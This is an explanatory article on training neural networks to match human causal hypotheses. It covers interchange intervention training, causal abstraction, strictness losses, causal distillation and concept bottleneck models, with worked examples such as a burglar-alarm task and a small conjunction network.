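# What happens when neural networks are trained to match a wrong human causal hypothesis

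## What it means for a causal hypothesis to be wrong

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. A training procedure gradually adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the right answers. The procedure normally leaves open how the network gets from the input to the answer, but people often have views about how the two are connected. A linguist may have a theory of how the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its parts, and a doctor may know which bodily processes lie between a meal and a rise in blood sugar. Researchers can write such a view down as a small model with named intermediate steps, and train a network so that its internal states match those steps and its outputs match the final answers.

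Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the main methods for training a network to match a human causal hypothesis, written as a small model, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They hoped that human knowledge would make up for gaps in the training data, and that the network would be easier to understand because anyone could reason about the small model instead. Both hopes depend on the small model being at least nearly right. Researchers have rarely trained a network to match a model they knew to be wrong, so much of the evidence about that case comes from incomplete models and related research. A model can also be wrong about the network even if it gives all the right answers.

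### Causal models and interventions

When a network processes an input, each of its units (often called neurons) takes on a number, called its activation, which later units use. Any intermediate steps could only be in the internal activations, those between input and output. Researchers can read and overwrite all of these.

A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a rule for each variable that computes it from others. The variables a rule depends on are the parents of the variable it computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines Y as a parent of X if changing Y alone changes X under some setting of all the other variables. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable per neuron, so researchers can compare it with a small causal model written by a human. They usually call the small model the hypothesis, or the high-level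 causal model.

Suppose a burglar alarm has a master switch a, a door sensor b and a window sensor c, each of them 0 or 1. It should ring (y = 1) when the switch is on and at least one sensor fires, so the task is y = a AND (b OR c). Here are three hypotheses about the steps in between:

- Hypothesis 1: V = b OR c, and then y = a AND V.
- Hypothesis 2: V1 = a AND b, V2 = a AND c, and then y = V1 OR V2.
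- Hypothesis 3: V = a AND b, and then y = V. The window sensor plays no part.

| Input (a, b, c) | Right answer | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the four inputs with a = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hypothesis 3 is wrong on one of the eight inputs. Hypotheses 1 and 2 agree on all eight, for the same reason that x(y + z) equals xy + xz, so no number of ordinary examples could distinguish them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a related general result about all the causal models that fit a set of observations without error. If a method learns from observation alone, its worst-case expected error about interventions is at least half the largest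 disagreement between any two of those models. This bound need not shrink to zero with more data of the same kind.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and recomputes everything that depends on it. When the master switch is off, setting V to 1 in hypothesis 1 leaves the alarm silent, but setting V1 to 1 in hypothesis 2 makes it ring.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

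An interchange intervention takes the chosen value from a second input. One runs the model on a base input, but replaces an internal value with the value it has on a source input. Take (0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source:

- In hypothesis 1, V is 1 on the source. After the swap V = 1, but a is still the base's 0, so y = 0 AND 1 = 0.
- In hypothesis 2, V1 is 1 on the source. After the swap V1 = 1 and V2 is still the base's 0, so y = 1 OR 0 = 1.

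The outputs differ because V1 already depends on the master switch. Copying V1 from the source into the base therefore also copies the source's switch setting, whereas in hypothesis 1 the switch is applied later, using the base's setting.

The same operation works on a network if one knows which part to change. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to write down a hypothesis, look for an alignment, and test it by swapping. An alignment assigns each variable of the hypothesis to a part of the network, such as a layer or a group of neurons. In the paper's example, a network adds three numbers. If some part of it holds the sum of the first two, then running the network on (1, 2, 3) while replacing that part's values with those from a run on (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks,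 calls the output that the hypothesis predicts after a swap the counterfactual label.

Write Π(V) for the part of the network aligned with V. The condition that matters is then

hypothesis(base, with V from source) = network(base, with Π(V) from source).

If it holds for every variable and every pair of base and source, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. The share of pairs for which it holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

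Suppose ordinary training on the alarm task has produced a network with only two internal parts, L1, which holds a AND b, and L2, which holds a AND c. The eight possible inputs make 64 ordered pairs of base and source. Hypothesis 2, with V1 on L1 and V2 on L2, matches the network on every pair for each variable. Hypothesis 1 has only one variable, V, and matches on 44 of the 64 pairs with V on L1, 44 with V on L2, and 40 with V on both parts together. So although hypothesis 1 gives the right answer for every input, it is false of this network wherever V is placed.

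Checking every pair soon becomes impractical. A task with four objects, each with three possible shapes, has 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs for each variable. Researchers working with real images or sentences test a random sample instead. A high score supports the alignment for the sampled pairs, but *PLOT* (2026) cautions that it does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

### Three senses of "wrong"

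Hypothesis 3 gives the wrong answer for the input (1, 0, 1). Swapping a value between an input and itself changes nothing, so ordinary accuracy is a special case of interchange intervention accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out. A network that correctly rings on (1, 0, 1) therefore cannot have hypothesis 3 as a causal abstraction under any alignment. Training a network on both the right answers and hypothesis 3 requires two different outputs for that input.

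However, hypothesis 3 still fits all the training data if nobody ever opens the window while the alarm is on and the door is shut, because the input (1, 0, 1) then never appears. A hypothesis that gives some wrong answers can also describe the inside of the network better than one that gives none. In the tiny network that holds a AND b and a AND c, hypothesis 3 with V on L1 matches on 52 of the 64 pairs, while hypothesis 1, which never gives a wrong answer, matches on 44.

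A hypothesis can also predict the right answers but describe a poor or unnatural way to reach them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Another computes the answer from all four objects in a single step and passes it straight to the output. The two circuits always give the same answer. Yet if the objects were faces and a child used the single-step method, it would be odd to explain her success by saying she noticed that the two faces in the second pair had the same expression.

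The difference matters for predicting how a system will cope when the task changes. A child who checks each pair and then compares the results should cope with arrows in place of faces as soon as she can tell up from down, because the rest of her method stays the same. We have no such reason to expect the single-step circuit to cope. Hypotheses 1 and 2 differ in a similar way. If we add a smoke detector d to the alarm, hypothesis 1 needs one change, to V = b OR c OR d, while hypothesis 2 needs a new variable, a AND d, and a new rule for y. Whether that makes hypothesis 2 a bad one is a matter of judgement, and a network might well learn it more easily than hypothesis 1.

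Finally, a hypothesis can be a sensible account of the task but false of the trained network. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, on a task whose answer is (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each o is true or false depending on whether certain items in the input are equal. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. The formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3) always gives the same answer, but interchange interventions showed that the model used the first formula. A hypothesis based on the second formula would therefore have described the task perfectly but been wrong about the model. The researchers trained the model on answers alone and imposed no hypothesis, so the experiment shows only that this sort of error is possible and that interchange interventions can expose it.

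Larger models also solve tasks in ways that a person might not think of. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week. A textbook hypothesis for such a task would use modular arithmetic, which would give the right answers but misdescribe how the model gets them.

More than one hypothesis can be true in this last sense. If the tiny alarm network had an earlier layer that only held copies of a, b and c, we could align the V of hypothesis 1 with the copies of b and c together. Swapping both copies would then give what hypothesis 1 predicts on all 64 pairs, even though no single unit computes b OR c, and hypothesis 2 would still be true of the later layer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in practice in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They tested two incompatible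 algorithms on a very small network trained on XOR (the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) and found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm. In a wider set of small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. A failed swap is therefore strong evidence against a hypothesis under a given alignment, but a perfect score may not rule out competing hypotheses.

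### How training can make a false hypothesis true

A causal hypothesis that is wrong about a finished network stays wrong, but one that is wrong during training can become correct, because the trainer can still change the weights to fit it. Interchange intervention training does this by training the network to give the output that the hypothesis predicts after a swap of internal activations.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to compute p AND q. The hypothesis has one variable that copies p and another that copies q, and it outputs 1 when both are 1. The network has two internal units, one holding 0.45p + 0.05q and the other holding 0.05p + 0.5q. It outputs 1 when their sum exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 when p = q = 1 and at most 0.55 on the other three inputs, so the network is correct on all four.

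A swap can combine the value of the unit for p on the input (1, 0), which is 0.45, with the value of the unit for q on the input (0, 1), which is 0.5. Both variables in the hypothesis are then 1, so it predicts 1, but the network's sum is 0.95 and it outputs 0. Each unit also depends slightly on the other input, and the network needs both of these small contributions to get over the threshold. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail for this reason, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

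One training step on one failed swap fixes all six and makes the hypothesis, which was false of the network, true of it. The weight of p in its own unit rises from 0.45 to about 0.50 and the weight of q in its unit from 0.5 to about 0.55, while the threshold drops from 1 to about 0.95. The four ordinary answers do not change.

Copying p and q is a good way to compute p AND q, so nobody in this example imposed a bad hypothesis. But the same reasoning applies to the alarm. A network that implements hypothesis 2 could in principle switch to hypothesis 1 without changing any of its eight answers, if it has enough units, and hypothesis 1 would then describe it correctly. Hypothesis 3 could also become true, but only if the network changed its answer on (1, 0, 1).

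### Kinds of error

When someone gets a hypothesis wrong, they have usually made an identifiable mistake. The table shows an example of each main kind of mistake for the alarm task, mostly as a change to hypothesis 1, and gives the number of inputs on which the altered hypothesis gets the wrong answer.

| Kind of error | Example | Wrong answers out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | hypothesis 2 without V2, so that y = V1 = a AND b | 1 |
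| Missing link | c does not feed into V, so that V = b | 1 |
| Superfluous link | b also feeds directly into y, so that y = a AND (V OR b) | 0 |
| Wrong rule | V = b AND c | 2 |
| Wrong alignment | V assigned to neurons that hold a | 0 |
| Too little detail | y computed from a, b and c in one step, with no V | 0 |

Three of the six don't change the answers on ordinary inputs. The least obvious of these is the superfluous link, an extra arrow from b to y. On ordinary inputs, V is already 1 whenever b is 1, so the arrow matters only when an intervention sets V to 0 while b is 1. For example, replacing V in the base (1, 1, 0) with its value from the source (1, 0, 0) sets V to 0. Hypothesis 1 then gives 1 AND 0 = 0, while the version with the extra link gives 1 because b is still 1 in the base.

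A hypothesis can be right to leave out a link even where the network has a connection. In most networks each neuron receives connections from every neuron in the layer before, so if a connection were enough to refute a hypothesis, any hypothesis that left out a link would be wrong. Geiger, Lu and colleagues make this point with their adding network. The part that holds the sum of the first two numbers may receive signals from the third, and may even correlate with it, but the hypothesis is still right to leave out that link if the third number has no effect on the output through that part.

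A good hypothesis can also fail if the alignment matches it to the wrong parts of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a swap after which the network and the hypothesis produce different outputs under the chosen alignment. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount that in the task with two pairs of objects, researchers could not match the pair-checking circuit to any sets of neurons in a trained network. They found it after rotating the activations, so that each variable corresponded to a direction running across many neurons. A trainer who imposes a hypothesis chooses the alignment in advance, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), on a network for people with type 1 diabetes, notes that different alignments can yield different results.

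A hypothesis with three or four variables must ignore nearly everything in a network with millions of neurons, but it can still be exactly true. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break this simplification into dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Sometimes less detail is better, which they illustrate with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too.

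Omitting a detail from a hypothesis becomes a problem when that detail affects the output in a way the remaining variables do not capture. Li and colleagues deliberately began with a hypothesis that had no intermediate variables, only the final answer to (o1 AND o2) OR o3, and looked for that answer partway through GPT-2-small. One location in the seventh layer scored about 0.78 on interchange intervention accuracy, but it tracked only o3. When o1 AND o2 is false, the answer equals o3, so on those inputs the location seemed to represent the whole answer. The missing variable, o1 AND o2, accounted for the failures. The researchers tested this hypothesis on an already trained network and did not train the network to match it.

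### What a wrong hypothesis might damage

Training a network to match a wrong hypothesis raises three concerns. The first is accuracy, the share of right answers on new data of the same kind as the training data. The second is behaviour under distribution shift, when new data differ systematically from the training data. The third is whether the hypothesis is a faithful explanation, which means it correctly describes how the network produces its output.

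Good accuracy is weak evidence about the other two. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers departed from the answer that the digits' shapes called for in 26% of cases, as often as a rule based only on ink colour would have. The experiment is only an analogue, since nobody had trained these classifiers to follow a hypothesis, but it shows that a classifier with perfect accuracy on familiar data can still make many errors when conditions change.

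Neither accuracy nor faithfulness guarantees that an explanation is true. An alarm network trained to match hypothesis 3 on data that never include (1, 0, 1) could reach perfect accuracy on those data, and hypothesis 3 could be an entirely faithful explanation of it, but the network would fail the first time a burglar came in through the window. A network that runs hypothesis 2 while its owner describes it by hypothesis 1 will ring correctly on any mixture of the eight inputs, but the description of how it does so will be false.

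## Training a network with interchange interventions

Interchange intervention training uses swaps of a network's internal activations as training examples. Each example is a pair of inputs instead of one, and its label is the output that the hypothesis predicts after a swap between them. A wrong hypothesis can therefore produce wrong labels. Their effect on the network depends largely on whether they contradict the correct answers to the task.

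### One training step

The trainer begins by choosing an alignment, which stays fixed throughout. For hypothesis 1 of the alarm task (V = b OR c, and then y = a AND V), this means picking the neurons that are to represent V. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a base and a source, say (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The alarm should stay silent on both, since no sensor fires in the first and the master switch is off in the second.
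2. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the neurons aligned with V.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
4. Make the same swap in the hypothesis. V is 1 on the source and a is 1 in the base, so the hypothesis predicts that the alarm rings.
5. Use that prediction as the label, and adjust the weights so that the network's output after the swap moves towards it.

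The trainer could instead show the network the input (1, 0, 1), which combines the base's switch with the source's sensors, but that would train only the answer. The swap also trains where the network stores information about the sensors, because the output can change only if the chosen neurons carry that information.

The quantity that training tries to reduce is the swap loss:

swap loss = sum over all b and s of Loss[hypothesis(b, with V from s), network(b, with Π(V) from s)]

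Here b is the base, s is the source, and Π(V) is the part of the network aligned with V. Loss is any measure of how far apart two outputs are. Geiger, Wu and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the label a low probability. *CAuSE* (2025), which trains a model to explain a classifier's decisions in words, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities.

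The trainer adjusts the weights using backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The calculation splits at the swapped neurons, with one branch going back through the run on the source, which produced the swapped values, and the other through the run on the base, which produced everything else. A weight that contributed through both runs gets a correction from each. Training therefore shapes both how the network computes the swapped values and how later layers use them.

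The same swap can test a finished network or train a new one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that the code for the two is nearly identical in *pyvene*, a software library for interventions. Training runs the swap as usual but also updates the network's own weights.

If a hypothesis has several variables, the trainer writes one swap loss for each variable and sums them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also let variables of the same type exchange values. In a task with four handwritten digits, for example, they copied the activations for the digit in one corner into the neurons for another corner. This adds to the hypothesis the assumption that the network should represent all four digits in the same format.

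### The conjunction network in numbers

The small network for p AND q from the previous section shows what a single step does. Its score is the sum of its two units minus 1, and it outputs 1 when the score is positive. Of the six swaps that fail, two give a sum of 0.95 and four give a sum of exactly 1, so none of the six scores is positive.

Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the unit for p. The units then hold 0.45 and 0.5, a combination that none of the four inputs produces, and the score is −0.05. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.4875 that the output is 1. The hypothesis says the output should be 1, so the error is 1 − 0.4875 = 0.5125. Each number in the network then moves by

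step size × error × effect of that number on the score.

A step size of 0.1 reproduces the weights that Geiger, Wu and colleagues report, so a number with an effect of 1 moves by about 0.051.

| Number in the network | Effect on the score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of p in the unit for p | 1 (p = 1 in the source) | 0.45 | 0.501 |
| Weight of q in the unit for p | 0 (q = 0 in the source) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
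| Weight of p in the unit for q | 0 (p = 0 in the base) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Weight of q in the unit for q | 1 (q = 1 in the base) | 0.5 | 0.551 |
| Output weight of the unit for p | 0.45 | 1 | 1.023 |
| Output weight of the unit for q | 0.5 | 1 | 1.026 |
| Threshold | −1 | 1 | 0.949 |

The first two rows depend on the source run and the next two on the base run. After the update, the same swap gives a score of about +0.13, and all 32 swaps match the hypothesis. The small weights that made each unit depend on the other input are still there, but they no longer matter because the network now gets over the threshold without them.

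### What zero loss guarantees

If the swap loss is exactly zero, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network. The swap loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each pair of base and source, so it is zero only if every term is zero. Provided that Loss is zero only when the two outputs agree, the network and the hypothesis must then give the same output after every swap, which is the definition of causal abstraction for that variable and alignment.

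The hypothesis can be a causal abstraction of the network even when the loss is above zero. In the conjunction network it already is one, although the loss on the example swap falls only from 0.72 to 0.63, because the logistic loss keeps decreasing as confidence rises. Geiger, Wu and colleagues consider this desirable, since a loss of exactly zero is not expected in practice.

The guarantee covers one variable at a time and requires zero loss on all pairs of inputs, but training on a large dataset uses only a sample of those pairs. So researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy instead.

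The simplest version of this accuracy gives every pair of inputs the same weight. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it more generally, relative to a probability distribution over swaps, and the choice of distribution can matter a good deal. Under hypothesis 1 for the alarm, only 12 of the 64 swaps change the predicted answer. In the other 52, either the master switch is off in the base or V has the same value in both inputs. A network that gave the right answers but kept nothing useful in the aligned neurons would therefore score 81%. For a task about the logical relation between two sentences, Geiger, Wu and colleagues drew 20 sources for each base and tried to ensure that ten of the resulting swaps would have an effect.

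The proof does not require the hypothesis to be a good account of the task, so a network trained to zero loss on a bad hypothesis still implements that hypothesis.

### What the loss does with a wrong hypothesis

When the source and the base are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the swap loss compares the network's ordinary answer with the hypothesis's answer. If the swap loss is zero, then network(b) = hypothesis(b) for every input b, including inputs where the hypothesis is wrong.

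Trainers usually add a second loss for the right answers to the task, and minimise a weighted sum:

total loss = w_task × task loss + w_swap × swap loss

With hypothesis 3 for the alarm (V = a AND b, y = V), the two losses conflict on the input (1, 0, 1), where the window sensor fires, because the task label is 1 and the hypothesis gives 0. If the task label has total weight A and the hypothesis's label has total weight B on the same network state, cross-entropy is lowest when the network assigns ringing a probability of A/(A + B). Training therefore leads the network to ring if A is larger than B and to stay silent if B is larger.

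B depends on how many swaps leave the network in the same state as no swap at all. Assume that the aligned neurons hold only a AND b, and that the trainer draws all pairs equally often. Six of the eight possible sources have a AND b = 0, as (1, 0, 1) does, so swapping from any of them changes nothing. The hypothesis gives the label 0 in each of these cases, so the weights are A = w_task and B = 0.75 × w_swap. If w_task = w_swap, the network rings with a probability of 1/1.75, or 57%. This is the right answer, but without much confidence, and the hypothesis fails on those six swaps. If w_swap is more than a third larger than w_task, the network stays silent despite the burglar, and hypothesis 3 becomes true of it.

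A more flexible network could almost satisfy both losses. Its aligned neurons would hold one copy of the whole input, and another part of the network would hold a second copy. When the copies agree, the network computes the right answer. When they differ, which happens only after a swap, it outputs a AND b from the aligned copy. This network answers all eight inputs correctly and still matches hypothesis 3 on every one of the 64 swaps except that of (1, 0, 1) with itself. In a dataset of 20,000 inputs, a random source would be identical to a given base only once in 20,000 draws, so the trainer might never notice the failure. A high score on sampled swaps therefore does not rule out a hypothesis with wrong answers, although this network is contrived and training may never produce anything like it.

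A hypothesis that gives the right answer on every input creates no such conflict, even if its internal steps are odd. Hypotheses 1 and 2 agree with the task labels on every input, so a network with enough capacity can reach zero on both losses with either one. The same is true of the hypothesis with the superfluous link from the earlier table, y = a AND (V OR b). The swap loss trains the network to let b trigger the alarm directly when V is 0. Only swaps produce this case, so the task labels provide no training signal for or against this behaviour.

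*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses this freedom to produce networks that solve the same task in different ways. The researchers first learned several explicit programs for the task, then trained networks to implement each one. The networks had two to six layers and internal representations of 32 to 2,048 numbers. All the programs were correct, so the experiment concerns alternative hypotheses rather than wrong ones.

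The network's architecture can still hinder training. In the task with four digits, Geiger, Wu and colleagues used an image network in which each neuron in the early layers responds to a small region of the picture. They had to align each digit with neurons directly above it, and aligning the digits with layers near the output did not work. On a navigation task, the choice of alignment substantially affected both performance and generalisation. The hypothesis gave the right answers in both tasks, and the problems came from aligning its variables with parts of the network that could not easily compute or use them.

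### Penalising the rest of the network

The swap loss only tests changes to the aligned parts of the network, so the other parts can affect the output even if the hypothesis gives them no role. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothesis that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three internal nodes, only one of which should matter. Suppose the aligned node holds 3x + 2, one spare node adds x to the output, and the other subtracts x. The spare nodes cancel out, so the output is correct both normally and when the aligned node is swapped. But changing just one spare node can change the output, even though the hypothesis predicts no effect.

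Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss, which swaps parts that the hypothesis does not mention and penalises any effect on the answer:

strictness loss = sum over all b and s of Loss[right answer for b, network(b, with U from s)]

where U is a part of the network that the alignment leaves out. For each pair of inputs, their algorithm updates the weights three times: once for a swap of an aligned part, once for a swap of an unaligned part, and once for the ordinary answer with no swap. Each update has its own weight.

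They developed this to make test cases for interpretability research. It is hard to check whether a method can find the algorithm inside a network if nobody knows the algorithm, so they built 86 networks with known algorithms. The networks are transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. For 85 of the networks, the hypothesis was a transformer that a compiler produced from a short program. The compiled version has mostly zero weights, unlike a normal trained network, while the newly trained version does the same computation with more realistic weights.

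The alignment in these networks was largely arbitrary. Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needed, and assigned each of the program's heads to a random head in the same layer. Their 16 main networks still reached 100% on held-out data, for swaps of both aligned and unaligned parts. When a network starts from random weights, no head has a function yet, so one head in a layer is as good a choice as another. An alignment can be more seriously wrong when the network already uses the aligned part for something useful.

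Fitting a correct hypothesis can still be difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the strict method to 30 further programs, each of which was correct by definition because it defined the task. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program did not compile in time, which left eight usable networks. So a network's failure to fit a hypothesis is, by itself, weak evidence that the hypothesis is wrong.

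One difficulty is balancing the three losses. When Gupta and colleagues varied the weight on strictness for four tasks, setting it to half of the other two weights gave the best results on average. Lower values let unaligned parts affect the output, and higher values made the aligned swaps less accurate. Results also varied with the random starting point, a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Most of their networks took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics processor, but *MIB* reports that a similar six-layer network took 70 hours for the final training run alone, after a search for good weights.

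Under ordinary training, a network can match an incomplete hypothesis and still give the right answers, but strict training makes these two goals conflict. Suppose someone proposes V1 = a AND b for the alarm, so that y = V1 OR (a AND c), with no variable for the second half. This hypothesis gives the right answer on every input. The tiny network from the previous section, with a AND b in L1 and a AND c in L2, matches it on all 64 swaps of L1. But L2 is now an unaligned part, and swapping it changes the answer on 16 of 64 pairs, so the strictness loss penalises it. Moving everything into L1 would not help, because swapping L1 would then also copy the source's a AND c, which contradicts the hypothesis. This problem does not come up in the benchmark of Gupta and colleagues, whose programs list every step.

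The strictness loss applies only to the kind of inputs used in training, so an unaligned part could start to matter on unusual inputs. It also cannot detect a constant contribution. If the aligned node holds 3x and a spare node always holds 2, swapping the spare node between inputs replaces 2 with 2. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by setting unaligned parts to zero. This had little or no effect in most of their main networks, but in one of them, zeroing the median unaligned part changed the answer in 75% of cases. They point out that many researchers consider this test unreliable, because the network may never normally produce a value of zero. Replacing each unaligned part with its average value instead had almost no effect.

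The algorithm swaps one unaligned part at a time, so it could also miss a variable that is stored redundantly. If three unaligned parts all held a AND c and the network used the majority value, no single swap would change the answer, and the missing variable could survive strict training.

### Copying a larger network

Interchange interventions can also transfer a computation from one network to another. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by matching its outputs and sometimes its internal activations too. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) ran both networks on the same base and source, swapped activations in corresponding layers, and added a loss that trained the student to predict the same words as the teacher after the swap. The teacher supplies the labels instead of the hypothesis, so no human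 has to write down the intermediate steps. But a human still has to decide which student layers correspond to which teacher layers, and may choose wrongly.

The teacher was BERT, a 12-layer language model that fills in missing words, and the students had six or three layers. Wu and colleagues tried three maps between student and teacher layers. The "full" map paired every student layer with a group of teacher layers, the "middle" map paired only the middle layers, and the "late" map paired the student's first two layers with layers near the end of the teacher. The table compares all three with ordinary distillation on the same data. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the missing word, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD tests how well a model answers questions about a passage. Higher is better on both.

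| Student | Training | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | ordinary distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 79.99 |
| 6 layers | with swaps, middle map | 14.32 | 76.71 | 81.32 |
| 6 layers | with swaps, late map | 14.93 | 76.80 | 81.01 |
| 6 layers | with swaps, full map | 13.59 | 76.67 | 81.33 |
| 3 layers | ordinary distillation | 29.51 | 67.42 | 68.38 |
| 3 layers | with swaps, middle map | 26.04 | 69.30 | 70.23 |
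| 3 layers | with swaps, late map | 25.97 | 69.01 | 70.21 |
| 3 layers | with swaps, full map | 24.85 | 69.36 | 70.50 |

Every map beat ordinary distillation on all three measures. The gains on GLUE and SQuAD were about one point for the larger student and about two for the smaller one. The full map gave the best perplexity, but on GLUE the differences between maps were smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The late map looks the least natural, since it pairs the student's first layers with some of the teacher's last, but it did about as well as the others on the language tests. Wu and colleagues did not try a map they expected to be bad, such as a reversed or random one.

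Two experiments did, by matching activations directly, with no swaps during training. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) trained three-layer students to imitate the layers of 12-layer teachers in normal, reverse or random order, or with every student layer matched to the teacher's middle layer. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, students that started with weights copied from the teacher scored 77.4% with no layer matching, 79.7% with the normal order, 79.2% with the reverse order and 79.3% with a random order. Reversing the order lowered scores more for students with random starting weights, from 72.5% to 69.3%, but they still did better than with no matching, which gave 63.2%. On one task that involved turning data into text, every kind of matching made students with random starting weights worse.

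Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, found that a bad map between student and teacher substantially reduced the student's accuracy. They matched individual attention heads instead of whole layers, and used only heads that earlier research had linked to the task. To decide which heads corresponded, they removed each one and paired student and teacher heads whose removal had a similar effect on performance. Training then pushed the heads in each pair toward the same pattern of similarities between inputs. For comparison, they also paired heads at random. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3, and the table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter student.

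| Training of the student | Tracking which object is in which box | Reasoning about people's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers and heads paired by effect | 0.82 | 0.65 |

With random pairs, the student performed worse than it had before training, even though it was still learning from the answers of a more accurate teacher. The random pairs imposed a deliberately wrong alignment on a network that could already do part of the task, whereas the random heads used by Gupta and colleagues had no earlier role in the network to disrupt.

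Yu and colleagues suggest why the layer map mattered so little in their experiment. They measured the angle between pairs of teacher layers from the student's activations and found that it was mostly less than 90 degrees. Training therefore moves the student in roughly the same direction whichever teacher layer it imitates. Individual heads are more specialised, so a head that imitates the wrong partner may lose its own function without gaining a useful one. This would explain both results, although the two experiments also differ in their models, tasks and measures of similarity.

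## Concept bottlenecks and supervised intermediate steps

Interchange intervention training needs a hypothesis that can predict the output after any swap. A simpler approach is to label the intermediate steps in each training example and train the network to predict those labels as well as the answer. The best-known version is the concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a list of human-named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. If the list leaves out something the answer depends on, the network either loses that information or encodes it in its predictions for the listed concepts.

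### Predicting the concepts first

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that identify a bird's species from features a birdwatcher might use, such as wing colour and beak shape. The first part of the network, g, takes a photograph and produces a score for each concept, such as "has black wings". The second part, f, predicts the species from those scores alone. To convert an ordinary network, they resized one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and added a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept's label. The concept labels are needed only during training, since the finished network predicts the concepts itself.

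They tried this on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts. They also tried it on 36,369 knee x-rays, where the network graded the severity of arthritis from ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The combined loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where the task loss measures the error in the final answer, each concept loss measures the error in one concept, and λ sets how much the concepts count. There are three ways to train the two parts:

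- **Independent training:** g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential training:** g learns first and then stays fixed while f learns from g's scores.
- **Joint training:** both parts learn together by minimising the total loss, so errors in the final answer also change g.

In joint training, a λ of zero gives an ordinary network with no concepts, and a very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training. Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. Joint training misidentified 20% of the birds, compared with 24% for the other two methods, while all three did about equally well on the x-rays.

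### The hypothesis that a bottleneck encodes

A concept bottleneck encodes the hypothesis that the answer depends on the input only through a list of concepts. The designer chooses the concepts, and f learns from data how to compute the answer from them. So, unlike interchange intervention training, a concept bottleneck cannot impose a wrong rule for computing the answer. But the designer can still omit a concept, include a useless one, or supply wrong labels.

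The bird labels are partly wrong by design. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority attributes of its species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings. For a crow with unusual or hidden wings, a network may be able to predict the black-wing label only by recognising the species first, which reverses the order of steps in the hypothesis.

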